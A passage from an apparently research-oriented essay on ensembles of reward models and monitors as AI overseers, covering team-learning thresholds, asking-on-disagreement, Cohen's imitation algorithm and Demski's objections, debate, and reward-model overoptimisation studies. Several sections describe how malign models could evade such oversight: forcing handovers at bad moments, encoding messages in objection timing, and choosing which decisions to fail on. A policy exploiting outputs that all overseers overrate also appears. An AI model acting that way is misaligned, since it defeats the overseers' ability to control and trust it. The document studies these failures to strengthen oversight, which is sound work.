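correct ones in the group. Because m is greater than n/2, this number is at least 1.

The group may also contain learners that have settled on wrong programs. One can run each program on the inputs whose values have arrived, allowing more computing time as the data grow, and drop any program that returns a wrong value. The group has finitely many programs, so every program that ever returns a wrong value is eventually dropped. The remaining programs either compute f or fail to answer on some inputs.

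The combined program runs the remaining programs in parallel and returns the first answer that any of them gives. It always gives an answer because at least one of them is correct, and the answer is always right because none of them returns wrong values. For example, if three of five learners are correct, the rule keeps three. Two of those may fail to answer on some inputs, but the third supplies the missing answers.

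At a success ratio of exactly one half, 2m − n is zero, so the group may contain no correct learner. With learners A and B, the group has room for only one. A never changes its program, so it always stays in the group, even on the sequence 7, 0, 0, 0, …, where B is correct. Including both learners also fails. On a self-naming function, B may keep changing its program, so the combination never settles. Until the data refute B's latest program, that program can also give a wrong answer before A's program gives the right one.

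If a majority of the members are correct, the rule doesn't even need the data. Osherson and colleagues describe a rule for teams of three that receives only the members' programs. It follows a pair of members and moves to another pair whenever one of the two changes its program or their programs contradict each other. Eventually it reaches a pair that does neither. At most one of the three members is wrong, so this pair includes a correct one. The correct member's program answers on every input and the other program never contradicts it, so the first answer from either program is right. When only a minority is correct, even having the data is not enough, because A and B defeat rules that receive every value of f.

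### Limits on combining a correct majority

The combined program in these proofs need not be any member's program, and Osherson and colleagues show that this freedom is necessary. They construct a team of three learners and a set of functions on each of which two of the three succeed. No rule can replace this team if it must always return one of the members' current programs, but a rule that merges the programs can succeed on the same functions.

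The combined learner can also be slower than the team. For every rule that works for all teams with a correct majority, there is a team and a function for which the rule settles only after a majority of the members have settled on correct programs.

A closer parallel to an unidentified correct minority arises when team members differ in accuracy. Suppose a learner succeeds if its final program is wrong on only finitely many inputs. A rule can still combine a successful majority into a successful learner, but Osherson and colleagues prove that the result cannot always be as accurate as the most accurate member. In their proof, two members of the team output program number f(0), while the third assumes that this program is wrong on exactly one input and looks for the correction.

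If program f(0) is correct, the first two members are exact, and the third never settles because it keeps changing which input it corrects. If the program is wrong on one input, the third member corrects the error and is exact, while the other two each make one mistake. So for every such function, at least one member ends up with an exact program, and the first two end up with at most one mistake each. No rule for combining the members always produces an exact program, because no single learner can learn all of these functions exactly. A combination can match the majority's accuracy of at most one mistake, but it can't always include the correction that only the third member makes.

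### When a learner may answer only once

Finite learning raises the threshold to 2/3, a result that Ambainis's survey traces to Freivalds's work on learners that use randomness. To combine a team in which m of n members are correct, a single learner waits until m members have answered. At most n − m of these answers are wrong, so at least 2m − n are right, and the right ones outnumber the wrong ones whenever 3m is greater than 2n. The combined program runs all m answers and returns a value once more than half of them agree on it. With three correct members out of four, at least two of the first three answers are right.

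The learner needs this vote because it can't wait for the data to refute a wrong answer. If two of the three members are correct, one of the first two answers may still be wrong, which would leave the vote tied.

No cleverer method works at that ratio, as a team of three learners shows. Member 1 answers with program number f(0), and member 2 with program number f(1). Member 3 waits for the first nonzero value after those two, then answers with a program that outputs the values so far followed by zeros. Suppose a single learner could replace this team. The recursion theorem lets us write two programs that contain each other's numbers and simulate the single learner. While the single learner has not answered, both programs compute a function that begins with their two numbers and continues with zeros.

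The single learner must answer at some point. Otherwise the zeros continue forever, members 1 and 2 are both right, and the single learner has failed to learn the function. Once it answers, the programs of members 1 and 2 differ at the next place, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 2, and both give zeros after that. Two members succeed on each of the resulting functions, member 3 and either member 1 or member 2. The single learner has only one program, which can't be right on both functions.

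This problem could be solved with more computing power, in the form of a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A learner with this device could check whether the first two members' programs will ever disagree, and withhold its answer if they will. A theorem by Kummer, reported in Ambainis's survey, implies that a halting oracle lets one finite learner replace any team with a success ratio above 1/2. At ratios of 1/2 or below, no oracle is enough to replace every team.

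For example, a team of two learners can cover the zero function and every function with exactly one nonzero value. One member answers at once that the function is zero everywhere. The other waits for a nonzero value and then answers with the values so far followed by zeros. A single learner cannot cover all these functions, because after seeing enough zeros it must answer that the function is zero everywhere, and the nonzero value can still arrive afterwards. Unlimited computing power would not help, since the data seen so far do not show whether a nonzero value will come. So when a decision is final, part of the advantage of a correct majority over a correct minority does not come from limits on computation.

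In finite learning, the size of a team matters as well as its fraction of correct members. Jain, Sharma and Velauthapillai discovered that teams with two correct members out of four can learn a class that no team with one out of two can, a result Ambainis describes as surprising. Teams with three out of six or five out of ten do no better than teams with one out of two, while teams with four out of eight do as well as teams with two out of four.

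The branching argument explains the advantage of the team of four. The team starts with two members whose answers agree and two in reserve, so the function can branch twice. When the first member of a rival pair answers, the function branches, and that answer is wrong on at least one branch. On that branch, the pair can succeed only if its other member is right. When the other member answers, the function branches again, and that answer is wrong on at least one of the new branches. At each branching, one of the team's two matching answers becomes wrong and a reserve member replaces it. At the end, two of the four are therefore right, while both members of the pair are wrong.

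The pattern becomes irregular below one half. Ambainis lists 24/49 and 20/41 as the next success probabilities at which finite learners that use randomness gain power, and the full proof for the range from 12/25 to 1/2 takes more than 100 pages. In *Probabilistic and Team PFIN-type Learning*, he considers learners that may output only programs that always halt, and proves that an algorithm can decide whether two success probabilities give these learners the same power. The complete list of success probabilities at which their power changes is so intricate that a simple formula for it seems unlikely.

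### Learning from positive examples only

The learners so far receive every value of f, so the data eventually contradict any program that returns a wrong value. This changes when a learner has only positive examples. In Gold's version for languages, the unknown object is a set of whole numbers that some program can list. The learner receives the members in any order, possibly with repetitions, and has to settle on a program that lists exactly that set. The data never show that a number is missing from the set, because a number that has not appeared may still appear later.

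Two simple learners show the effect. One always outputs a program that lists all whole numbers, so it succeeds if the set being learned contains every whole number. The other outputs a program that lists only the numbers received so far, so it succeeds if the set is finite.

Gold's classic argument shows that no single learner can cover both cases. Suppose we give the learner the number 0 repeatedly until it outputs a program for the set {0}, as it must to succeed on that set. We then add 1, repeating 0 and 1 until it outputs a program for {0, 1}, and continue with 2, 3 and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its program. The programs are all trivial, and each can be written to halt on every number, so the failure here comes only from the lack of negative examples.

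Osherson and colleagues prove that the threshold for languages is 2/3. Above it, the rule keeps the m learners that settled longest ago, as it does for functions, and then accepts a number if more than half of their programs list it. The arithmetic is the same as in finite learning. Taking the first answer no longer works, because the data can't rule out a program that lists too many numbers. The data also can't rule out a program that lists too few, since it might list the missing ones later.

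Osherson and colleagues give an example of a team with two correct members out of three. Each language in the example names two programs and contains a number of marks, which may be infinite. If the number is odd, the first program lists the language; if it is even, the second does; and if it is infinite, both do. Member 1 always outputs the first program, member 2 always outputs the second, and member 3 switches between them as marks arrive, so two members succeed in every case. But a single learner that follows the count never settles if the marks go on forever, and one that stops following it may have the wrong program when the marks end. Osherson and colleagues prove that no other strategy for a single learner avoids both problems.

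The threshold falls back to a bare majority if the members are consistent, meaning that every program they output lists all the numbers received so far. Suppose two of three such members have settled. Both their programs list the whole language, because every number in it eventually arrives. At least one of the programs lists nothing else, so the numbers that both list are exactly the language.

A bare majority is also enough if the learner may keep changing programs, as long as all its programs are correct from some point on. Osherson and colleagues note that the combined program can then use a vote, accepting at each moment the numbers that a majority of the members' current programs list. *On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines* derives a threshold of 5/6 for learners that may alternate between at most two correct programs. The combined learner is also limited to two, which makes its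 task harder. If it may alternate among more programs than each member may, a success ratio just above 1/2 is enough.

| Data | What counts as success | Ratio above which one learner can replace any team |
|---|---|---|
| All values of a function | One final program, after any number of changes | 1/2 |
| All values of a function | A single answer | 2/3 |
| Positive examples of a language | One final program, after any number of changes | 2/3 |
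| Positive examples of a language | At most two correct programs in alternation | 5/6 |
| Positive examples of a language | Correct programs that may keep changing | 1/2 |

No threshold in the table is below one half. Those above one half depend on details such as whether a learner must settle on a single program, which matter little to someone who only needs correct verdicts. The failure of one correct member out of two depends less on such details. The proof with learners A and B holds even if M is allowed to keep changing its program forever, because it shows that M keeps making wrong predictions.

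### What carries over to overseers

Unlike the learners in the non-union theorem, a reward model or monitor returns a verdict on every case. If every program in Gold's model also returned a value on every input, one correct member would be enough for a team of any size to learn functions in the limit. The rule would list every program that any member has output, in order of appearance, and use the earliest one that agrees with all the values received so far. A correct program joins the list at some point. Only finitely many programs come before it, and each wrong one among them eventually returns a wrong value and is ruled out.

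The non-union theorem therefore doesn't prove that one correct reward model among several is useless. If a developer learns the true value of every past output, and one of n unchanging overseers is always correct, the developer can follow one overseer until it errs, then move to the next, and make at most n − 1 mistakes. The halving algorithm can reduce that number further. These methods don't help a developer who can decide only once, as with an irreversible action. For finite learning, where the learner also decides only once, Ambainis's survey gives the same thresholds of 2/3 and 1/2 when all programs halt.

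The more serious difference is that developers usually don't learn the truth about most cases. Without the truth, a correct minority doesn't help recover the right verdicts, for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards. If two monitors always disagree, developers see the same verdicts whichever one is right, so any rule based only on the verdicts is wrong in one of the two situations. The same is true of any team in which at most half the members are guaranteed to be correct, because the team may split into two equal groups that disagree.

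Many developers are somewhere between these extremes, and the results for positive examples describe one such position. Suppose a developer learns about harmful actions only when they cause visible harm, and never investigates the actions that a monitor stops. The developer may discover that a monitor missed a harmful action, but never that it stopped a harmless one. Elimination then removes monitors that flag too little and keeps those that flag too much. Investigating a sample of flagged actions would supply the missing negative examples.

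The adversary in the impossibility proofs also affects how far to trust the results. The function that defeats M contains a simulation of M and sets its next value to contradict M's prediction. Ordinary data are not generated this way. Optimisation is closer, since it favours outputs that the combined overseers overrate, but a policy only selects outputs and cannot change their true values. The theorems show that no rule works for every team, but they do not estimate how often a sensible rule fails with a particular set of reward models.

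These results also concern only eventual success. A learner in Gold's model may output a million wrong programs before settling on a correct one and still succeed. If the wrong programs had controlled something important in the meantime, that success might be worth very little.

These results don't contradict the lowest-score guarantee, which gives a lower bound on the true value of what a policy does without identifying the correct member or the best output. Learners A and B allow a similar guarantee. A program that returns a value only when both learners' current programs return it will never return a wrong value once the correct learner, whichever it is, has settled. On 7, 0, 0, 0, …, it returns 7 for the first input and nothing for the rest, because program 7 returns a value only for the first input.

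## The case for settling disagreements with outside truth

A program that answers only when the ensemble's members agree leaves some inputs without an answer. The third view is that developers should get the missing answers from outside the ensemble. When members disagree, the developer runs a test, consults an expert or investigates the case, and acts on the result. If one fixed member is always correct, the developer can also rule out every member that got the case wrong.

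The thresholds from team learning don't rule out this approach, because overseers return a verdict on every case. The hard part is providing a referee, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the truth. How hard that is depends on how often the developer needs the referee and how much the referee has to know.

### Three ways to use the truth

Suppose that N monitors each classify every action as harmful or harmless, and that one of them is always right. If all the monitors agree about an action, their verdict is correct, because the correct monitor gives the same verdict. The developer therefore needs the truth only about disputed actions. If the developer learns the truth after each dispute and discards the monitors that were wrong, at most N − 1 disputes can arise, because each one eliminates at least one monitor. The developer must still decide how to handle a disputed action before learning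 the truth.

The halving algorithm follows the majority of the remaining members and, once the truth is known, deletes every member that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining members, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, compared with N − 1 for following one member at a time. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives a weighted version for a developer who trusts some members more than others. With yes-or-no verdicts, each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight, so if a correct member starts with a share w of the weight, the algorithm makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or at most one if that member starts with half the weight.

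*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework called KWIK, in which a learner may say "I don't know" and receive the truth, but must be accurate whenever it answers. With a finite list of candidates, the learner answers when all the remaining candidates agree and asks when they don't. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a short proof that N − 1 questions are enough for N candidates, because every question removes at least one candidate and the correct one always stays. The main drawback it mentions is the memory needed to store every candidate, which matters for enormous classes of hypotheses but not for eight reward models.

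The developer can instead use the any-flag rule, which blocks an action if any remaining monitor flags it, then audit every block and delete the monitors that flagged a harmless action. The correct monitor flags every harmful action and no harmless one, so it stays in the ensemble and no harmful action gets through. Each false block removes at least one monitor, so there can be at most N − 1 false blocks. The developer never needs the truth about an action that went ahead, which is useful when harm can stay hidden for months. The developer can also skip the audit when all the remaining monitors flag an action, because the correct monitor is one of them.

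This limit on false blocks assumes that each audit ends before the next dispute begins. If up to k more disputed actions arrive during an audit, one bad monitor can block k + 1 harmless actions before it is removed, and the limit rises to (N − 1)(k + 1).

With eight monitors, halving makes at most three mistakes, as the ensemble shrinks from eight to four to two to one. Asking takes at most seven questions, and audited blocking makes at most seven false blocks. These worst cases come from different sequences of events. If the monitors err one at a time, the developer has to ask seven times, but halving makes at most one mistake because the majority is right until only two monitors remain. If the monitors split evenly each time, halving can make three mistakes, but the developer also needs only three questions to identify the correct monitor.

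Judged by these worst cases, asking is better if a mistake is more than 7/3 times as bad as a question. With 1,024 monitors, the worst cases are 10 mistakes and 1,023 questions, so a mistake has to be about 100 times as bad. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as the extreme case in which a mistake is infinitely bad and a question is not. It also mentions a relaxed version in which the learner may make a fixed number of mistakes.

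Allowing one mistake reduces the worst case for the developer of the eight monitors from seven questions to two. Suppose the developer follows the majority when the smaller side has one or two members, asks first when it has three or more, and always learns the truth afterwards. Before any mistake, the developer asks at most one question, because the answer leaves at most five monitors, and the smaller side of five can't exceed two. If the majority then turns out to be wrong, at most two monitors remain, and one more question is enough to choose between them.

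### Noisy truth and imperfect members

All these bounds depend on deleting members after a single error, which is dangerous if the referee is sometimes wrong. If the referee errs 5% of the time, there is a 30% chance that it answers at least one of seven questions wrong, and a wrong answer deletes the correct member. The remaining members may then agree on something false, and the referee won't be consulted because there is no disagreement to settle. Asking the referee each question five times and taking the majority answer cuts the total risk to about 0.8%, but requires asking 35 times instead of seven. This works only if the referee's errors are independent. A human expert who always misjudges a certain kind of case will give the wrong answer each time.

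If no member is perfect, halving eventually deletes all of them. The usual repair is to reduce weights instead. Give each member a weight of 1, halve the weight of every member that errs, and follow the side with more weight. When that side is wrong, at least half the total weight falls by half, so the total drops to three quarters or less. After M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. A member that has made L errors still has a weight of (1/2)^L, which can't exceed the total, and it follows that

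M ≤ 2.41 (L + log₂ N)

With eight members, the best of which errs 10 times, the combination makes at most 31 mistakes. Choosing a member at random in proportion to its weight does better over a long run. With a suitable penalty for errors, the expected number of mistakes over T cases is at most

L + √(½ T ln N)

The second term is the regret, the number of mistakes beyond those the best member makes. With eight members, it is about 102 mistakes in 10,000 cases, or 1%, and about 0.1% in a million cases. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports a bound of the same form for infinite classes of hypotheses. That bound replaces the logarithm with Littlestone's dimension, which is the best possible mistake bound when some hypothesis is perfect.

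Regret bounds give much less assurance about disasters than about average performance. They count every mistake equally, and they guarantee only that the ensemble's performance will approach that of its best member, whose own errors may include the ones that matter most.

When no member is perfect, there is no limit on how many questions the developer may have to ask to settle disagreements. Suppose two monitors take turns being right, which is an instance of case-by-case correctness. Acting when they agree is still safe, because one of them is right in every case. But the developer can't delete either monitor, and they may disagree on every action, so the developer may have to ask about all of them.

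Audited blocking works better. If the best monitor never misses a harmful action but raises up to e false alarms, the developer can wait until a monitor's (e + 1)th false alarm before deleting it. No harmful action gets through, and there are at most (N − 1)(e + 1) + e false blocks.

| Procedure | Worst case with eight members, one perfect | When the truth arrives | If no member is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
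| Halving | 3 mistakes | After the action | Use weights; mistakes stay close to the best member's |
| Asking on disagreement | 7 questions | Before the action | No limit on questions |
| Audited blocking | 7 false blocks | After the block | 23 false blocks, if the best monitor misses no harm and raises 2 false alarms |

None of these procedures protects against an error that every member makes on the same case, since nothing then prompts the developer to ask.

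### Imitating a person without exceeding them

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the method of asking when members disagree to a system that acts. The system imitates a person, called the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. The paper's example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. A ruined relationship with a client can't be started over, and no simulation covers every client's needs. The ensemble consists of candidate models of the demonstrator, each of which assigns a probability to every possible action.

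People don't always act the same way in the same situation, so one surprising action can't refute a model. Each model instead has a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the algorithm multiplies the weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. At each step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them.
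2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The fourth model drops out. The other three assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to "left" and the rest to "right". The imitator goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.3, and hands over half the time.

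If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. The reasoning is the same as for the lowest-score rule, except that scores are replaced by probabilities, which have the advantage of a common scale. An action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero, which averaging the models would not achieve. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the information to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then exploit that probability.

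Handing over to the demonstrator also adds some risk. If the first model in the example is true, the demonstrator goes right 30% of the time. Under the algorithm, the imitator goes right 30% of the time and the demonstrator goes right another 15% of the time, for a total of 45%. In general, if θ is the probability of a handover, a single step can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1 + θ. These factors could compound over many steps, so the method's safety depends partly on handovers becoming rare.

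Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If |A| is the number of possible actions and w the true model's initial weight, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because this is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, although handovers may never stop completely. The true model always remains among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, so a developer who wants more safety chooses a smaller α and accepts more questions. Together, these results imply that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. Unlike earlier theory of imitation, this result needs no limit on how bad an event could be.

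The algorithm performs much better than the theorem guarantees in the one example that Cohen and colleagues simulate. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow that client's preferences. The imitator chose among about half a million models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of this length.

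Cohen and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The true model has to be among the candidates, which they call infeasible in many realistic contexts. The developer also has to choose α well below the true model's initial weight, which is usually unknown.

### Demski's objections and Cohen's replies

Michael Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is the problem that training may produce a model with its own goals, which behaves well during training and pursues those goals later. Cohen claimed to bound what such a model could achieve, but added that eliminating these models in practice might not be easy.

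Three months later, Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, discussed a general version that he called the consensus algorithm. It takes a set of hypotheses, such as the hundred most probable ones or the results of a hundred training runs, acts only when they agree, and otherwise asks for feedback. Demski accepted the central guarantee that if one hypothesis is benign and at least as accurate as the rest, malign hypotheses can only agree with it or block an output. He doubted that the conditions could be met with reasonable resources, and Cohen answered him in the comments.

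The resources required depend on how many models it takes to include a benign one. Demski estimated that if 10% of training runs gave a safe system, about ten models would make a high chance of safety, and that if 0.01% did, it would take about 10,000. These estimates are optimistic, since ten independent runs with a 10% chance each include a safe model only 65% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 44 runs. Demski's more serious point was that the runs are probably far from independent, because our uncertainty is mostly about whether the training method works at all. If there is an even chance that the method never produces a safe model, no number of runs can raise the chance of success above 50%.

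Cohen replied that a system that picks the single most probable hypothesis already has to weigh all the others, so keeping the runners-up adds little work. He wasn't proposing to rerun training from many starting points. Demski answered that deep learning doesn't work this way, because it improves one model step by step, and the successive versions are too similar for their agreement to mean much. Checking consensus would therefore require separate training runs, and N models would take N times as much compute to train and run. Cohen granted that he had no method for extracting diverse models from a neural network. He thought the theory had reduced inner alignment to that problem, which deserved more than a few hours' attention before anyone gave up on it. Demski has the stronger argument about the compute required today, but Cohen's point that an open engineering problem doesn't refute a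 theorem is also fair.

A benign model must also remain in the ensemble. Demski gave the example of a system that imitates a woman called Sally. No model captures everything about her. A benign model happens to predict her opinions on flowers well, and a malign one her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to Sally, the benign model makes worse predictions and may be dropped. The remaining malign models could then agree on something harmful. Including an exact model of the person from the start would avoid this, but Demski estimated that including an exact copy of his own brain would take 10¹⁰⁰ or more hypotheses.

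Cohen answered that knowing about butter has nothing to do with being malign. A thorough search should produce both benign and malign models with each piece of knowledge, so only their relative weights matter. He conceded that a less thorough search might miss the benign version. Demski found this a new way of looking at the problem and reserved judgement. The theorem requires one true model. Cohen's answer instead requires the search to find a benign counterpart to every well-informed malign model, which the theorem doesn't cover.

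Another commenter, SoerenMind, suggested sampling hypotheses from a Bayesian posterior and looking for inputs on which they disagree. This approach requires only case-by-case correctness, meaning that at least one hypothesis is safe on each input, rather than a fixed member that is correct on every input.

Demski's "deal-breaker" was that malign models can choose when the system asks for help. A model could force a question during a difficult driving manoeuvre, or when asking would set off a harmful chain of events. Cohen replied that the imitator copies what the person would do on taking over at that moment, so if the person would crash, the imitator would crash too, whether or not it asked. A driver could also get a few seconds' warning and start steering in a simulator before taking control. A malign model could hide a message in the timing of its objection, but it can object only once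 before its error removes it. Choosing one moment among a million conveys about 20 bits, and Cohen thought it implausible that so little information could cause a catastrophe.

Cohen's claim of a single objection fits the enumeration algorithm better than his own. Suppose there are two actions, the demonstrator takes the first 90% of the time, and a malign model gives each 50%. The imitator then hands over with probability 0.4. Each handover is only weak evidence against the malign model. If it starts with the same weight as the true model and α is 10⁻¹⁴, removing it takes nearly 90 handovers on average. A malign model could therefore influence the timing of many handovers, though it couldn't decide exactly when each one occurs.

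The questions can also come very late. Two programs can agree for an extremely long time and then differ, and Demski pointed out that no computable function of the programs' length bounds how long this can take. Even if the system asks at most N − 1 questions, the last could come after years of agreement, so developers can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has finished asking. Cohen considered this a minor problem, since one person could be on call for many copies of the system. The exchange ended unresolved, and Demski promised to return to it. Cohen's replies seem adequate for tasks that can wait for an answer. For other tasks, a system that asks when its models disagree needs a safe default, such as blocking the action.

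### Disputes that a weak referee can settle

So far, the referee has known the truth about every disputed case. Some disputes concern work too long for the referee to check, but an honest party to the dispute can help narrow down what needs checking.

In refereed delegation, a client with little computing power gives the same long calculation to two servers, at least one of which is honest. Both servers start from the same state, so if their results differ, there must be a step where they go from agreeing to disagreeing. The client can find this step without repeating the calculation. It asks both servers for the state at the halfway point. If their answers match, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each question halves the range, so about 20 questions are enough for a million steps. The client then has one state that both servers agree on and two versions of the next. It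 performs that step itself and sees which server is wrong.

The dishonest server can't avoid detection by changing its answers during the search. The honest server always gives the true state, so when the search ends, the state both servers agree on is true and the dishonest server's version of the next state is false. In practice the servers send short cryptographic hashes of the states, so the client doesn't have to read all of a large memory.

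The method extends to N servers with one honest member, because each dispute eliminates at least one server. Eight servers need at most seven disputes, or about 140 questions and seven steps of calculation. A majority of the servers may be dishonest, and the client need not be able to do the whole calculation. But the task must consist of definite steps that the client can carry out. Running a program meets this requirement, but judging whether an answer is helpful or a plan is wise does not.

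### Debate

Debate applies a similar idea to arguments. *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), traces the method to Irving and colleagues (2018). Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other picks one of these to dispute. They repeat this with each disputed claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check. If every claim splits into two, an argument 20 levels deep contains about a million final claims, but the judge has to check only one. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best strategy.

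An honest debater is not enough if that debater can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. An honest server has calculated every state itself, so it always knows whether the other server went wrong before or after the halfway point. But a debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of a complicated argument for it is wrong. In a description of its alignment research, UK AISI calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can produce, in a reasonable time, an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Suppose an argument has a thousand plausible steps, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. An honest debater who picks a step at random has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the error, and otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong.

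Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of pointing to a flaw. The prover then has to find an estimate that is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9% and still reject the conclusion. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't offer a better estimate, so it no longer benefits from the argument's obscurity.

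The protocol has its own assumptions. The conclusion must be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't overturn it. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may begin by elaborating the problem, and an error there invalidates everything that follows. An honest prover must also estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pursue. As with other results about the best strategies in a game, the guarantee applies to trained systems only if they learn those strategies in training.

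Human judges may be wrong in systematic ways that a debater can learn to exploit. UK AISI is looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a small, unknown share of wrong human answers could change the result. Such protocols would assume a limit on how often the judges are wrong, which is a weaker assumption than that they are always right.

Even when everything works, the guarantee covers only a share 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions may be dishonest in a thousand of them. Random failures might be tolerable, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose which decisions to fail on, and a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm. One remedy would be to let the overseer decline cases it can't judge safely, as a KWIK learner does. If one of N members is perfect, such a learner needs to ask at most N − 1 questions. UK AISI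 lists as an open problem whether an overseer in debate can abstain in this way and still keep the total loss within a fixed bound.

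## Does any reward model stay correct while a policy is optimised against all of them?

The lowest-score rule can give a false guarantee only when every member overrates the same output. Asking for help when members disagree has the same weakness. How far developers can trust either approach depends on whether optimisation finds such outputs.

Researchers usually test for this by optimising a policy against an ensemble while tracking the policy's score from a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did with a single reward model. If the gold score falls while the ensemble's lowest score keeps rising, the members probably share an error. This isn't certain, because the lowest score is only a lower bound on the other members' scores. A gold score that never falls is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that the policy found no shared error that the gold model can detect.

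### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A fine-tuned language model generated two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model was used to label the better one. The researchers then trained five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, on these comparisons. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree about that often.

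For best-of-n sampling they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. This took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. Without label noise, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average from optimising against each member separately. With noise, the gain was up to about 75% (up to 70% in the abstract). The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

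These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are clearer. With noisy labels and members of 44 million parameters, the response chosen by the lowest-score rule had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty. By this measure, most of the benefit came from combining five models, and the choice of rule added little.

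The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered more in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises a policy's reward through repeated small changes. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, both prevented overoptimisation without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality significantly. In a longer experiment with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best for 10,000 training steps.

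Even in the study most favourable to ensembles, unrestrained reinforcement learning apparently reached outputs that all five members overrated. It also reached many that only some of them overrated. When PPO maximised the mean score on noisy data, the variance among the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, but with the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs the members disagreed on, and a cautious rule can avoid those errors.

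Coste and colleagues also optimised against each member separately. In best-of-n sampling, the member with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. This is some evidence that one member of an ensemble can stay reliable under optimisation that misleads the others. Choosing a member by its held-out loss would have picked the wrong one, which favours rules that don't require knowing which member is reliable. But best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the starting policy produces. Reinforcement learning can make a policy produce responses that the starting policy would almost never give, so a member that stays reliable under best-of-n sampling may fail under reinforcement learning.

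### Members with different pretraining

The five reward models in that study all came from one pretrained language model, so they may make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether greater variety helps. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed for each model to set its initial parameters and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

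A pretraining ensemble consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, consists of five that share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks and from examples labelled for whether one text supports another for the third.

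On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed similarly. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when one of them was used to select outputs. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.2 points higher than a single random summary. The gain was 2.0 points when measured by models with the same pretraining and 1.7 points when measured by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared under a differently pretrained model, and less than half of that inflation was visible using a model with the same pretraining. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

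A more varied ensemble should therefore catch more errors, and it did. The results below, for the largest members, show how often a larger reward model, T5-XXL, rated the selected output better than one from the starting policy.

| Reward used to choose the output | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
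| Fine-tuning ensemble, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

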